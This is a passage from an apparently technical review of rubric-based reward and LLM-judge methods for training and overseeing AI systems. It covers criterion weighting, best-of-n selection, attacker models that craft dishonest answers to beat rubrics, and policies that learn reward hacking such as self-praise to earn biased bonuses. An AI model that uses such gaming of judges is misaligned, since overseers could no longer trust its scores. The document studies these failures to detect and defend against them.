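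One compromise is to give points for other criteria only when an answer meets one essential requirement. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, gives extra reward for meeting the rubric only if the final answer is correct. The training method compares each answer with the others in its set. Without this condition, a wrong answer with good citations could score above average in a set where nearly all the answers are wrong, and training would then reinforce it.

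Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, apply this idea to whole rubrics. Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a model mark such dependencies before training starts. During training, it reduces the score of any criterion whose prerequisites are missing, and then adds up the weighted results:

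$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's own score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and $q_i$ is the adjusted score. The product runs over the prerequisites $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ is absent. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies.

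Suppose a chest-pain rubric includes the criterion "says what to do until the ambulance arrives", and advising the user to call an ambulance is a strong prerequisite for it. If the judge scores the prerequisite at 0.1 and the dependent criterion at 0.9, the dependent criterion's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, whereas a plain sum would count the full 0.9.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law after training on a plain sum of the criterion scores, and 72.6 after training with GEAR. A strict version, which removed all credit when a prerequisite was missing, scored 64.0. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

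Lv and colleagues attribute the strict version's poor result to noisy judging, which is plausible. If a judge wrongly rejects one criterion in ten, an answer that meets every criterion will pass a group of three 73% of the time but a group of eight only 43% of the time. Noisy judging may also explain why *AdvancedIF* could use a strict reward after training its judge for the task, and why partial credit did no harm in ProRubric.

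Lv and colleagues also tested a plain sum of criteria reworded so that each one stated the conditions it depended on. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement without its method of combining them.

However, all of these benchmarks score answers against rubrics, so they mostly measure coverage. When people compared pairs of answers and had a preference, they chose GEAR's over the plain sum's 73% of the time, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric. The study doesn't report whether judges without the rubric would prefer either method's answers to the untrained model's. GEAR also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

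### Equal weights, unequal influence

A weighted sum can also depart from its own stated weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that return a continuous score for each criterion, based on how much more probable the judge finds "yes" than "no". They define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score on answers that truly meet it and on answers that don't:

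$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

Meeting criterion $k$ therefore raises the weighted total by $w_k \Delta_k$ on average. If the judge's scores run from −10 to 10 on spelling but only from −2 to 2 on whether an argument is sound, spelling has five times as much influence on the total when the weights are equal. The developer would see equal weights in the formula and have no reason to suspect the imbalance.

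Met-or-not-met verdicts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The gain is then the rate at which the judge credits answers that meet the criterion minus the rate at which it credits answers that don't. If those rates are 95% and 5%, the gain is 0.90. If they are 80% and 50%, as they might be for a vague criterion, the gain is 0.30, so meeting that criterion adds only a third as much to the policy's expected reward.

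Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious correction, made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels, which no developer would have during training. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion, and dividing by it magnifies the errors along with the signal.

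They propose clipping the scores instead. For each question, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score among the answers and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end, so one extreme score can no longer outweigh several moderate ones. This raised the 75.3% to 77.2%. With a stronger judge, clipping added between half a point and five points, depending on the dataset. When Fan and colleagues used the rewards to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, its score on a separate writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw scores and to 52.2 with the clipped ones.

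The ranking tests treat the answer that meets the most criteria as the best one. By that standard, an answer that meets nine trivial criteria ranks above one that meets the eight that matter, so a more accurate ranking would only train the policy to maximize the sum more closely. The writing benchmark is a more independent check, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that additive training did no harm in writing. Fan and colleagues didn't test clipping as a training reward in medicine, where the sum did the most damage.

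## Selecting and searching for answers a judge likes

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the answer the judge scores highest, favors overrated answers even though the model doesn't change and so can't learn to exploit the judge. The winning answer usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it.

The risk grows with the number of answers sampled per question. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's answers contains something that makes the judge give it undeserved full marks. With four answers per question, there is a 4% chance that at least one is like this. With 100 answers, the chance is 63%. Training can raise the risk further, because it makes such answers more common.

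### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

A simple model shows what best-of-n selection can achieve. Take many answers to one question, and let $q_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, measured in standard deviations above or below the average answer to that question. The judge's score $s_i$, on the same kind of scale, mixes quality with an error $z_i$:

$$s_i = \rho\, q_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_i$$

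Here $q_i$ and $z_i$ are independent and normally distributed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same question. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The highest of n scores has an expected value of $m_n$, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so the expected quality of the winner is $\rho\, m_n$. A perfect judge would achieve $m_n$, and a random choice would achieve 0. The share of the possible gain that the judge captures, called recovery, is therefore

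$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\rho\, m_n - 0}{m_n - 0} = \rho$$

For four answers, $m_4$ is 1.03. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 picks answers that are on average 0.28 standard deviations better than a random choice, compared with 1.03 for a perfect judge. The winner's score is 1.03 standard deviations above average, so almost three quarters of its apparent lead is error. With 100 answers, the winner's score is 2.51 standard deviations above average and its quality is 0.68 above average, so both the benefit and the error are larger.

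In this model, sampling more answers always helps, because scores track quality as well at the top of the scale as anywhere else. A real judge's scores may not. If the judge overrates a few answers so much that they outscore the best ones, then with a large enough n the top-scoring answer will usually be an overrated one, and quality will fall, as it did in the training runs.

### The wrong correlation

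Developers often check a judge by calculating one correlation across all questions and answers, which can be much higher than $\rho$. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, and compared its scores with reference scores released with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation among answers to the same question was only 0.27. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

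The overall correlation (0.47) is higher than the correlation among answers to the same question (0.27) because some questions get better answers than others, and the judge's scores reflect this. Differences between questions account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore contribute only $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.19 \times 0.26}$, or about 0.06, of the 0.47. The rest comes from differences between questions, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

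Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the questions.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a question | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The simple model predicts every recovery figure here, and GPT-5's, to within six percentage points. It did much worse in a pilot that was closer to normal use, where all four answers came from the same model. The correlation within a question was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. But the pilot had 24 questions, which gives recovery a standard error of nearly 20 points, so chance could explain the result.

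Weak candidates can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at choosing between good answers.

### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5 recovered less than the 27% that the model predicts, partly because it tied 67% of pairs. It seems to tie so often because it gives similar answers the same few scores. The small number of distinct scores probably isn't the main problem, since rounding scores to 20 levels in a simulation reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

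Having the judge compare answers directly removes most ties. In an audit of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 rated the two answers equal in 59.8% of pairs when it scored each answer separately and in 3.9% when it compared them. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The audit included 500 easy pairs, each with one unhelpful answer, which raised the recovery figures, but GPT-5 judged the same pairs both ways.

The advantage disappeared when judges had to choose among four answers by comparing all six possible pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain this way, compared with 26.2% using separate scores, and used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 recovered 68.6%, compared with 79.8% using separate scores. The GPT-5 test had only 40 questions, and 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. The results are still a reason to test direct comparison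 on sets of the size the developer will use.

Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On a sample of 500 questions, averaging five of GPT-5's scores for each answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the broken ties must have been between answers the judge could barely tell apart.

Summed criterion scores may tie less often than overall ratings. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports rewards recorded during training on medical and scientific questions. When small judges marked each criterion as met or not met in a separate call, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. The tasks and judges differ from Landesberg's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Giving two answers different sums also helps only if the better answer gets the higher sum.

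### Larger sets and longer searches

Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection with up to 40 answers per question. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote answers to 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. A judge saw the whole rubric and gave each answer one score from 0 to 100. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the winning answers on each rubric item, and the weighted sum of those grades was the final result.

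Selection improved the result in all 32 combinations of model, subject, judge and number of answers. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40, or 2.2 times as much. The simple model predicts a ratio of 2.1, because the expected maximum rises from 1.03 to 2.16. So there is no sign that stricter selection reduced quality as the item-by-item grader measured it.

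This is good evidence that choosing by an overall rating also raises the summed score. But the judge and the grader used the same rubric, so a rubric gap like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found wouldn't show up in the result.

Selection can also start before an answer is finished. In beam search, the model writes several possible continuations, the judge keeps those it rates most promising, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that this usually helped, but for Llama 3.1 8B on scientific questions it lowered the item-by-item score. A single ordinary answer averaged 55.1. With four continuations at each step and one kept, beam search averaged 40.5 with one judge and 45.7 with the other. With 20 continuations and five kept, it averaged 51.0 and 54.8. One possible reason is that a judge has to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, and wrongly dropping a continuation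 early rules out every answer that could have followed from it.

Judges do even worse on long pieces of work. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on research agents, AI systems that search for sources over many steps and then write a report. A language model made copies of the agents' work with one fault in each, such as a citation to the wrong source, and people checked the copies. A judge succeeded if it scored the original above the faulty copy. None of the 14 judges did so more than 55% of the time on reasoning, tool use or final reports. This means that the judges often missed the fault, though not that they did worse than guessing, since a tie also counted as a failure.

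Accuracy fell further when a judge had to score the original above four to seven faulty copies at once. The fall was largest for records of the agents' steps and smaller for final reports. Part of the fall comes from requiring the judge to get every comparison right. If a judge scores the original above each copy half the time, independently, it scores the original above all of five copies only 3% of the time. The test is also stricter than most uses of best-of-n selection, where choosing a report with one small fault may do little harm.

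*Time to REFLECT* also compared overall scores with averages of several ratings, but only on pairs. For whole reports, averaging raised the accuracy of all four judges tested, including GPT-5.4's from 32.0% to 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12.5% to 32.5%. For the agents' reasoning steps, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 22.9% to 37.1% but made little or no difference to the other three. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding ties, since an average of several ratings can take more values than one rating.

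### Answers aimed at the rubric

In ordinary best-of-n selection, the model writes its answers without seeing the rubric. To measure how badly the rubric can fail, testers can instead use an attacker, a model that sees the rubric and tries to score well without giving a good answer.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability. An honest answer has to explain this. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence proved that the drug doesn't work. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

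Each task comes with a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The model writing the rubric sees only the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then writes the attacker's answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

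On 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. Qin and colleagues then studied 45 hard tasks, chosen because attacks had succeeded against rubrics from at least two of three models. Attacks succeeded there against 63% of the rubrics from Claude Opus 4.8 and 82% of those from Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. These figures are averages over several drafts per task. For 27 of the 45 tasks, attacks succeeded against some of Opus 4.8's six drafts and failed against others. A developer who tests one draft therefore learns little about the next, even when the same model writes both from the same instructions.

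The success rate also depends heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificate. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model for one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody established which checker was right, so comparisons between rubrics that share a checker are more informative than any single rate.

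Specific criteria didn't necessarily make a rubric safer. A crude rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Single-draft rubrics from seven of the 11 models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a detailed criterion exactly which false claim to make. But the detailed rubrics from Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 did better than the crude one, so this can't be true of detailed rubrics in general.

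Selection without an attacker was much safer. For 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. In five tasks, all the answers violated the certificate, so the judge had no honest one to pick. In the other 13, it never picked a violating answer. That is encouraging, but a judge with a true failure rate of 20% would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time. Training falls between this test and a deliberate attack, because the policy doesn't see the rubric but gets feedback on many answers.

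### What repair achieved

The simplest fix is to ask for a better rubric. Qin and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to make sure its rubric rewarded faithful use of the evidence. On the hard tasks, the rate of successful attacks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

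Rubrics written directly from the certificates stopped all 45 attacks. This result was partly guaranteed, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as violations. Still, it shows that a rubric for these tasks can avoid rewarding dishonest answers if its writer knows the limits of the evidence.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested and repaired rubrics meant for reuse across many questions. An attacker wrote answers to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a separate model checked for the second without seeing the scores. Before repair, 46.4% of attempts scored highly and defeated the criterion's purpose. For each criterion, a model then studied the judge's mistakes and proposed new wording, such as a limit on when the criterion applies or a cap on the score. Roy and colleagues accepted a change only if it reduced successful attacks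 on separate test data without lowering agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

The repairs reduced the rate of successful attacks to 36.0%, which is more than three quarters of the original rate. Agreement between judges hardly changed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.531 before and 0.519 after. Auto-Rubric, an existing method of writing rubrics, had a lower rate of successful attacks, 30%, without this repair. Judges agreed most when using rubrics from another method, AgentEval, which wasn't the most resistant to attack.

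Other repairs add missing criteria. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Voices, One Reward* that a model writing a rubric from one general viewpoint overlooks whole aspects of quality, which lets poor answers score well. Their method has the model write three to seven criteria in each of five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. The method then pools the criteria, removes exact duplicates and adds up the scores.

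One question in their paper asks for the investment strategies and operating history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-role rubric gives points for covering every company, yet a response that briefly describes a few famous ones passes. The multi-role rubric rewards admitting that the request is impractical and proposing a workable scope. Four of its nine criteria penalize faults, versus one of nine in the single-role rubric, so it also corrects some of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their training rubrics.

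When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the multi-role rubrics and judged with them, it picked the better answer 74.5% of the time on RewardBench 2, a test of judges, compared with 64.4% for the best alternative. When Fu and colleagues used the rubrics to train a small model, it scored 3.4 points higher on HealthBench Hard than with the best single-role rubric. Neither result measures resistance to attack.

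### Overall and summed scores under equal pressure

None of these studies shows whether an overall score or a summed score stays more reliable under the same amount of search. *Time to REFLECT* compared the two only on pairs, Zhang and colleagues selected answers only by overall score, and the attacks in *ImpossibleRubrics* and *PReMISE* targeted only rubrics.

In the simple model, the gain from selecting answers by their summed rubric score depends on how much of quality the rubric covers and how that part correlates with the rest. Suppose a rubric covers half the variance in quality among answers to a question, and a judge scores every criterion perfectly. If the other half is unrelated to what the rubric covers, the summed score's correlation with quality is $\sqrt{0.5}$, so selection recovers 71% of the possible gain. If the two halves have a correlation of −0.5, as completeness and conciseness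 might, recovery falls to 50%. Scoring the criteria again wouldn't help in either case, because the judge already scored them perfectly.

Suppose an overall rating reflects all of quality but has an error with the same variance as quality. That rating also recovers 71%. If the error is random, averaging four ratings raises recovery to 89%. But if half of the error variance comes from a fixed bias, such as a liking for confident answers, averaging can't remove that half, and recovery rises only to 78%. The better score to search with therefore depends on whether the rubric's gaps or the judge's fixed biases reduce recovery more on the task.

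An experiment could measure this directly. One unchanged model would write 64 answers to each question, and one judge would score them in three ways: an overall rating without the rubric, an overall rating with it, and a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each rubric criterion. To equalize the compute, each overall rating would average as many calls as there are criteria. Each method would select the highest-scoring of 4, 16 and 64 answers, with ties broken at random. Experts who saw neither the rubric nor the scores would compare the selected answers with one another and with a randomly chosen answer.

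The experts' verdicts would show whether each method kept improving as n grew or began to favor overrated answers. If one method recovers 30% of the possible gain from choosing among four answers and another recovers 40%, their choices differ in quality by only 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably would take roughly a thousand questions. Choosing from 64 answers would take fewer questions, because the same difference in recovery produces a larger difference in quality. In a second part of the experiment, an attacker could receive the instructions for each scoring method and make the same number of attempts against each, and the same experts would decide which attacks had succeeded.

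## Using both signals to oversee AI systems

Selection and training both tend to find a judge's mistakes, so anyone who relies on a rubric to oversee an AI system needs a reason to think it will hold up. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Single items are easier to judge than a whole answer.
2. People can find the judge's errors on single items.
3. Together, the items cover what matters.
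4. The rule that combines them keeps the right priorities.

### Objections and replies

Some rubric items are easy to judge, such as whether an answer says to call an ambulance. But "contains no incorrect statements" is about as hard to judge as the whole answer, and in RAND's tests the stronger judges did no better, and often worse, when the rubric was split up. Defenders of rubrics can concede this, because a developer can still compare the judge with experts on each item and rewrite or drop the items it gets wrong. A bad overall rating doesn't show the developer what to fix.

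Finding the errors usually takes a better judge than the one used in training, and the better judge may make the same errors. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reference panel matched expert labels no better than the strong training judge did. But credit for an item has to rest on something in the text, so a reviewer can ask for the sentence that earned it. In *OPD Before RL*, requiring support from the text halved the average score of self-certifying answers. The errors may also consist mostly of undeserved credit. *Rubric Dropout* compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts late in training with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini gave a lot of credit that Sonnet rejected, but withheld credit that Sonnet would have given on at most 3.1% of criteria. An auditor in that situation could recheck only the credited items.

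The weakest premise is that the rubric covers enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why omitted qualities suffer, and the medical policies that lost to their untrained versions are an example. But a rubric only has to list what the policy is likely to sacrifice, not everything that anyone values. A developer can learn what that is by watching training and adding items as faults appear, though this still requires somebody to notice faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

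A weighted sum of rubric scores lets easy points make up for a missed essential one, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripling the weight of critical items didn't prevent this. But because the sum is written down, a developer can test it before training, by adding filler to some answers and deleting the key advice from others, and can replace it with a stricter rule such as ProRubric's. A judge that gives one overall rating also combines the criteria somehow, but nobody can inspect or replace that rule.

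A more accurate judge scores individual rubric items more reliably, but it doesn't add missing criteria or correct bad priorities. A policy trained with it will follow a flawed rubric more closely. The overall verdict is most useful for these two problems because it isn't limited to the rubric's criteria.

### Disagreement as an alarm

One way to use both signals is to train a model on the rubric and periodically have a judge without the rubric compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. This can catch padding, irrelevance and other faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run with a strong judge, this check would have exposed a problem that the rubric score didn't reflect.

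How often the rubric-free judge prefers the earlier model is a more useful warning sign than the number of conflicts. By the end of that run, the rubric favored the trained model on 86% of questions, so even a rubric-free judge choosing at random would have disagreed with it about half the time. On 40 questions, a random judge would favor the earlier model at least 27 times only about 2% of the time. The panel favored it on 78% of questions, so it would be expected to do so about 31 times in 40. With three judges and both answer orders, this check takes 240 calls, while a medical training run involves grading about a million answers.

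The result can depend on which model does the checking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached nearly opposite conclusions about the science answers, so a check using one would have stopped the run and a check using the other would have let it continue.

The two signals also won't disagree about a fault that both judges reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, with a bonus for praising its own answers. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 23.7 after this training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus, 8.5 without it, and 10.3 before training. A developer who looked only at the overall comparison would have picked the model trained with the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits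 it learned match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, though, and the pattern didn't repeat when the model was trained on HealthBench, where its Arena-Hard score fell to 8.5 with the same bonus, compared with 10.6 without it.

Using a different company's model for the check lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since even a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only two or three independent votes. People therefore have to review some of the pairs.

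### A judge with a known bias

The self-praise bonus comes from CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built to study reward hacking under controlled conditions. Two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B, grade every answer. One applies the rubric and gives a clean score. The other checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and returns $b = 1$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the combined score:

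$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout.

In principle, hacking begins when the policy gains from the bias while true quality stalls or falls. In practice, CHERRL dates the onset using the average gap between the combined and clean scores at each step and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. The researchers smooth both curves and find the first step at which both have passed set thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and report the range from earliest to latest.

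Neither measure requires the clean score to have stopped rising. In the formula, the gap is $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so both measures track how widely the policy has adopted the feature. The onset therefore shows when the feature spread, which isn't necessarily when quality began to decline.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
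| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of finding the feature in an answer with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in any other answer. If 5% of the good answers and 9% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (5/95)/(9/91), or 0.53.

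In most cases, the policy learned features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because training reinforces whole answers. When a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. Training for quality discourages features that appear mostly in poor answers.

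No ratio in the table is much above 1, so the table supports only the narrower claim that features taking hold early were roughly unrelated to quality, while those taking hold late were associated with worse answers. The kind of feature also predicts the timing about as well as the ratio does, since self-praise came late on both tasks and particular words came early on both. Still, the pattern held when the researchers changed $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 1.0. If their explanation is right, a policy will often first exploit the biases that look most like real improvement, such as a judge's preference for detail.

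After onset, features that were harder to write seem to have spread more slowly. In most runs, a feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of bonus size. When simply told to use each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

### Dating the onset from training logs

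Real training runs have no clean score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the onset without one. Their agent saw the questions, rubrics, answers and combined scores at each step. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what shortcut the policy had learned, measured how common the shortcut was, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

The best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the layout run, whose onset is vague. In the other five runs, the agent was never off by more than 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors, which evaluated each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

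This is a good result on an easy version of the problem. Each run had one planted bias, and a sudden habit of blessing the reader is easy to notice in a log. Missing advice would be harder to notice. All six runs contained hacking, so the totals don't measure false alarms. Comparing early answers with late ones also requires waiting for the late ones, so an alarm that had to work during training would have less evidence.

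### Dropping criteria at random

By the time a developer detects hacking, the policy already needs fixing. *Rubric Dropout* describes a training method meant to make hacking less rewarding from the start. At each training step, the method ignores a new random share of every rubric's criteria, keeping at least three. It grades all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so that no answer wins because its criteria were easier. A template that satisfies "well organized" on every question then earns those points only some of the time.

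On average, this leaves the policy's target unchanged. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be an answer's result on that criterion minus the average result of the 16 answers. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group (before the usual rescaling) has this mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

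Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points on criteria that hardly any other answer meets. One owes its lead to a single 10-point criterion, and the other to ten 1-point criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the single-criterion lead and only 1.6 for the other. A noisier lead is harder to learn from, so dropout should slow the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

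The study trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded their answers to questions from HealthBench Hard and from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table shows average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medical: no dropout / 30% / 50% | Science: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
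| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak on science questions, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout. But the developer needs a better judge to find that time, and Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

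Dropout adds no judge calls, and the score on the full training rubric hardly changed. But at 60% dropout, the largest model's medical score was half a point lower than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and training drops each with a probability of one half, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group gave better results in both subjects, but someone has to sort the criteria into groups first.

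All these scores come from grading answers against benchmark rubrics, so they don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer those answers. Dropout also can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions.

### New criteria, length penalties and vetoes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. A model compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences it finds into new rubric items. The method thus uses comparisons of whole answers to improve the rubric, and it improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. It requires extra model calls throughout training, and it can add criteria only for differences the comparing model detects. It also changes the meaning of the score from one step to the next, which makes progress harder to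 track.

Writing criteria in advance to target known faults takes fewer resources at training time, but the benefit has been limited. Ryu and colleagues' added criteria barely raised the trained medical model's win rate, and the extra criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered less than a third of the lost appropriateness. Somebody also has to write these criteria, and the judge has to apply them correctly, which the training judge in that second study often failed to do.

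A length penalty targets the most common symptom. HealthBench Professional's penalty is about 8 points per 1,000 characters, judging by KMed-31B's scores with and without it. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew by about 3,700 characters while the share of the rubric they met rose by about 13 points. At 8 points per 1,000 characters, the penalty for the extra length would have been about 30 points, so the policy would have had little reason to write so much. But some questions need a long answer, and a policy may leave out a warning to save space. Brevity alone also doesn't make advice suitable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit barely improved appropriateness.

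The overall verdict could also act as a veto. An answer would keep its rubric score only if a judge without the rubric found it no worse than the untrained model's answer. This would block answers that gain rubric points while getting worse. But the policy starts out identical to the untrained model, so a judge forced to pick a winner would at first veto about half of the policy's answers, more or less at random. Vetoes also reject good answers. Similarly, in *Cherry-pick Override*, letting one judge block a verdict reduced accuracy on clear-cut claims.

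A veto used in training becomes part of the reward, so the policy can learn to get past it, just as the policies trained by Liu and colleagues learned to earn top ratings from their judges. Using the overall verdict only to choose between saved versions of the policy puts much less optimization pressure on the verdict. That seems the better use, at least until someone has tested a veto over a long training run.

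### Safety rules and audit scores

Developers have combined the two signals to teach models when to refuse a request. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a language model checks each answer against short statements, such as that it contains a refusal or judges the user. The method adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness. It was evaluated with an F1 score, which is high only when answers are safe and needless refusals are few. The method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

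The researchers chose the weights so that the totals would rank sample answers in the order the safety rules called for. Because the totals were fitted to that order, their agreement with it isn't independent evidence that the rules capture safety. Refusals also suit this approach unusually well, because the developer decides what a correct refusal looks like and can write it down.

Harmfulness can be harder to break into parts. In RAND's test on replies to harmful requests, single ratings were much closer to people's verdicts than totals from a weighted tree of criteria. A model wrote those criteria, and better ones might narrow the gap.

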